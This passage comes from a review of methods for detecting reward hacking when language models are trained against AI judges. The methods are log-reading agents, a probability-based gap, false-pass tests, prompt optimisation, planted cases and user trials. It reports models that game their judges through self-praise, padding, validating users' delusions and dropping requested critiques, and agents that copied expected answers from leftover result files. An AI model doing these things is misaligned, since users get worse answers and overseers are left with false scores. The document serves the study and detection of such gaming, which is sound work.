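The hacked models did worse than the cleanly trained ones on tests of the task they had trained on. The model that learned to praise itself while following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while clean training raised the score to 33.3. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, did not show this drop. The self-praising model scored 10.5, the untrained model 10.3 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Four of the six hacked models stayed within a point of the untrained model. Wang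 and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may favor the same habits that the biased judge rewarded. Small differences on Arena-Hard could also be noise, but a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the damage.

### Reading the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It receives the rubrics and each output with its prompt, training step and overall score, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down the step where the count starts to rise. This assumes that the shortcut leaves a visible trace in the text and that the agent can recognise it as a fault.

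The log-reading agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, missed the onset by an average of 20 steps. Four of its six estimates fell within the range of plausible onsets, and the other two were at most six steps outside it. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by an average of 33 steps on the same model, so the search procedure seems to help. A simpler monitor, which read the trained model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps, found nothing in three of the six runs. The log-reading agent cost about five cents per run.

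All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. The agent also had complete logs, and by the end of a run the shortcut is widespread and easy to spot. A developer who wants to stop training in time has only the early outputs. The agent misdescribed some faults, such as calling the friendly phrases "meta-commentary padding", so a developer would still have to read the outputs before fixing the judge.

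People can use the same procedure. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to pick a suspected shortcut, count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read closely around the point where it becomes common. A convincing report shows that the shortcut was rare at first, rose sharply and kept earning rewards. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. An early version of the agent, built on another model, did this and placed an onset at step 631 instead of 116.

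Counting also gives qualitative testing more weight. The expert testers who felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off had only that impression to set against good test results. If a tester writes down the phrases or habits that seem wrong, the developer can count them in both the old and new versions. People can label a known habit consistently. Five members of Wang's team independently rated how strongly a shortcut showed in 120 shuffled outputs, and at least four of them gave the same rating in 84% of cases. But they had a definition of the shortcut, whereas a tester looking for an unknown fault has to notice it first.

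### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge during training, because it comes from the trained model's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

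$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell^{\text{without}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{with}}(o_{ij})\Big]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$th answer to question $i$, $N$ is 300, $K$ is 10, and each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11.

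A gap that moves towards zero means the model is learning to answer without the rubric as it would if it could see the rubric. If it starts learning tricks that fool the judge instead, the answers it writes without the rubric stop becoming more like the ones it would write with it, and the gap stops closing or widens again. The developer stops training when the gap is closest to zero.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. In tests with three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while stopping at the training judge's peak gave a score 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

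The method assumes that the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. Medical answers written with the rubric in view scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, far above anything the model wrote without it. But the panel scored them by that same rubric, so the scores only show that the answers met its criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, so a developer watching it would have continued the run. Yet the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

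The gap is cheap to compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

### False-pass tests

A false-pass test measures how often the judge passes outputs that are known to be bad. This rate is 1 minus the judge's specificity. The developer only needs to identify some outputs that are certainly bad, which is easier than measuring quality across the whole range.

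Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) show in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* why overall agreement can hide false passes. They had a small AI judge read 62 records of AI agents handling customer-service requests. A program had checked each agent's work against the company database and found 52 failures. In one failure, the booking system returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. A judge that failed every record would have agreed with the program 84% of the time, more than the AI judge did with either rubric they compared (77% and 73%), but it would have missed every success.

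Quinn and colleagues tested a new rubric that an AI model had revised using records with known outcomes. The judge passed 6 of the 52 failures with this rubric and 9 with a generic one. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper's summary says "roughly half". The evidence is also thin, because the two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three records. Those three account for both the gain in agreement, which the researchers call statistically insignificant, and the lower false-pass rate, which they present as their main result. With the new rubric, the judge passed only eight records in total, and six of them were failures.

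To detect divergence, the developer has to repeat the test on new failures, because a fixed judge's verdicts on a fixed set of bad answers will hardly change, however much the system has learned to exploit the judge. A human audit supplies the new failures at no extra cost. In the example of the tuned health assistant, 200 graded answers would include about 46 bad ones before tuning and 66 after. The judge would pass about 30% of the bad answers before tuning and 80% afterwards, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

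A developer can also create bad answers deliberately, as RubricArmor does before training. *Rubricon* (2026) has an AI model write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion, making it vague, shallow or subtly misleading wherever the rubric allows.

### Making the trick readable

Training stores what a model learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead improve the score by changing the model's written instructions. One AI model does the task, and a stronger one reviews the outputs and their scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the scores. After many rounds, the developer reads the final instructions. If the easiest way to score well is a trick, the instructions may state it.

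They tried this on three tasks with flawed scoring. In one, the reward was higher for agreeing with users' delusions, but only for users who trusted AI. One set of optimised instructions told the model to "validate" fears of surveillance "as real, credible threats". In another task, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise each link. The AI grader marked more strictly after reading those criticisms, so the model scored better by leaving them out.

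Biddulph and Carroll compared the instructions with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. On all three tasks, among models that hacked often, an AI monitor found the trick stated more often in the instructions than in the reasoning. The difference was largest on the word-linking task, where trained models almost never mentioned the trick.

In most of these experiments, the optimising model was told to look for exploits. Without that hint, it found the exploit much less often on the sycophancy and word-linking tasks, and only one run on each produced frequent hacking. In the word-linking run, the monitor detected the exploit for 32% of the hacked responses, compared with 93% when the optimiser had the hint and 1% for trained models' reasoning. On these two tasks, the monitor raised false alarms for only 4 of the 86 sets of instructions that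 led to little hacking.

The reader still has to recognise that an instruction is a hack. Biddulph and Carroll also had an AI model edit the optimised instructions to remove hacks. When they gave it only a general definition of hacking, it left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", because it hadn't been told that users had asked for criticism. The hacking rate fell only from 47% to 43%, but it fell to 25% when they described the specific hack.

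Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation, so a developer could use prompt optimisation before training to preview the hacks a model might learn. But it may miss hacks that are too complex to write down or that the model already uses without instructions. The study also covered only hacks simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning.

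### Held-out and planted cases

A frozen held-out set is a group of test cases the developer sets aside at the start and never uses for training or for revising instructions. If the score rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, the system has learned the training cases rather than the task. In Wahi's system, the models that propose changes have no access to the held-out cases, and the software reports only the overall pass rate on them.

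A small held-out set can detect only large failures. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case was worth 12 to 25 points.

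A larger set wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the same judge usually scores both groups. The developer has to assume that the judge is right about quality and only the choice of cases could mislead. In another of Wahi's projects, the judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, and an automatic optimiser exploited this by instructing the system to open every explanation with a block of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding faults in contracts. New cases scored by that judge would presumably have shown the same improvement.

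Wahi discovered the value of planted cases by accident. In a suite of 47 contract questions, one had a faulty answer key that treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, yet some agents scored 47 out of 47 because they had found old result files on the computer and copied the expected answers. With the files removed and no access to tools, the same system scored 68.1%.

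Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. A developer could do the same for a health assistant by asking for the dose of a drug that doesn't exist and putting an arbitrary number in the answer key. An assistant that gives that number has almost certainly seen the key. The test requires no theory of quality and works regardless of how the answers leaked. But it doesn't detect flattery, padding or missing warnings, and a system that deliberately failed the planted case would also go undetected.

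*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses impossible tasks to test the rubric instead of the system. Each of its 169 tasks pushes for a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, so an honest answer has to point out the conflict or the missing evidence. Each task has a list of claims an answer may and may not make. Another 48 answerable tasks serve as controls. On 45 selected tasks, answers written to exploit AI-generated rubrics succeeded at least 36% of the time, whichever model had generated the rubrics. They never succeeded against rubrics that followed the lists.

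These rates depend heavily on the AI checker that decides whether an exploit has succeeded. With the same rubrics, answers and judge scores, three configurations of the checker gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. A developer can therefore compare rubrics only if the checker stays the same, and a single rate means little on its own.

### Asking users in a controlled trial

All these methods leave out the system's users. To include them, a developer can randomly assign users to the old or new version and survey a sample from each group. Random assignment matters because users and their questions change over time. The survey should ask about something that training hasn't targeted. It can also be sent later, such as a week after a health answer, when the user knows whether the advice worked.

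Detecting a small change requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 62% in the share of users who say an answer helped, the developer needs about 9,300 responses from each group. If one user in 100 responds, each version must go to about 930,000 people. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't. If the new version makes dissatisfied users leave, fewer of them will remain to answer.

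Users still can't report a warning they didn't know was missing. To check safety and factual accuracy, the developer can have physicians grade a random sample of conversations from both groups without telling them which version produced each one.

| Method | What it assumes about quality | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit | Informed people recognise it when they read an output | Hundreds of expert grades per audit | Faults the graders don't notice, and small changes |
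| Reference judge | Another AI model tracks it better and makes different mistakes | Strong-model calls at every checkpoint | Biases that both judges share |
| Log-reading agent | A loss of quality leaves a visible pattern in the text | A few cents per run | Subtle faults, with an unknown rate of false alarms |
| Self-internalisation gap | Answers written with the rubric in view are good | Extra sampling, plus access to the model's probabilities | Anything the rubric leaves out |
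| False-pass test | Some outputs are certainly bad | New labelled failures each time | Kinds of failure missing from the sample |
| Prompt optimisation | A reader can recognise a trick once it is written down | Far fewer model calls than training | Tricks that are complex or already habitual |
| Frozen held-out set | The judge is right, and only the choice of cases could mislead | Cases lost to training | Exploits that work on any case |
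| Planted case | Nothing beyond knowing that no honest answer can pass | One written case per suite | Everything except leaked answers |
| User survey in a trial | Users can tell whether an output served them | Thousands of responses and weeks of waiting | Omissions and errors that users can't see |
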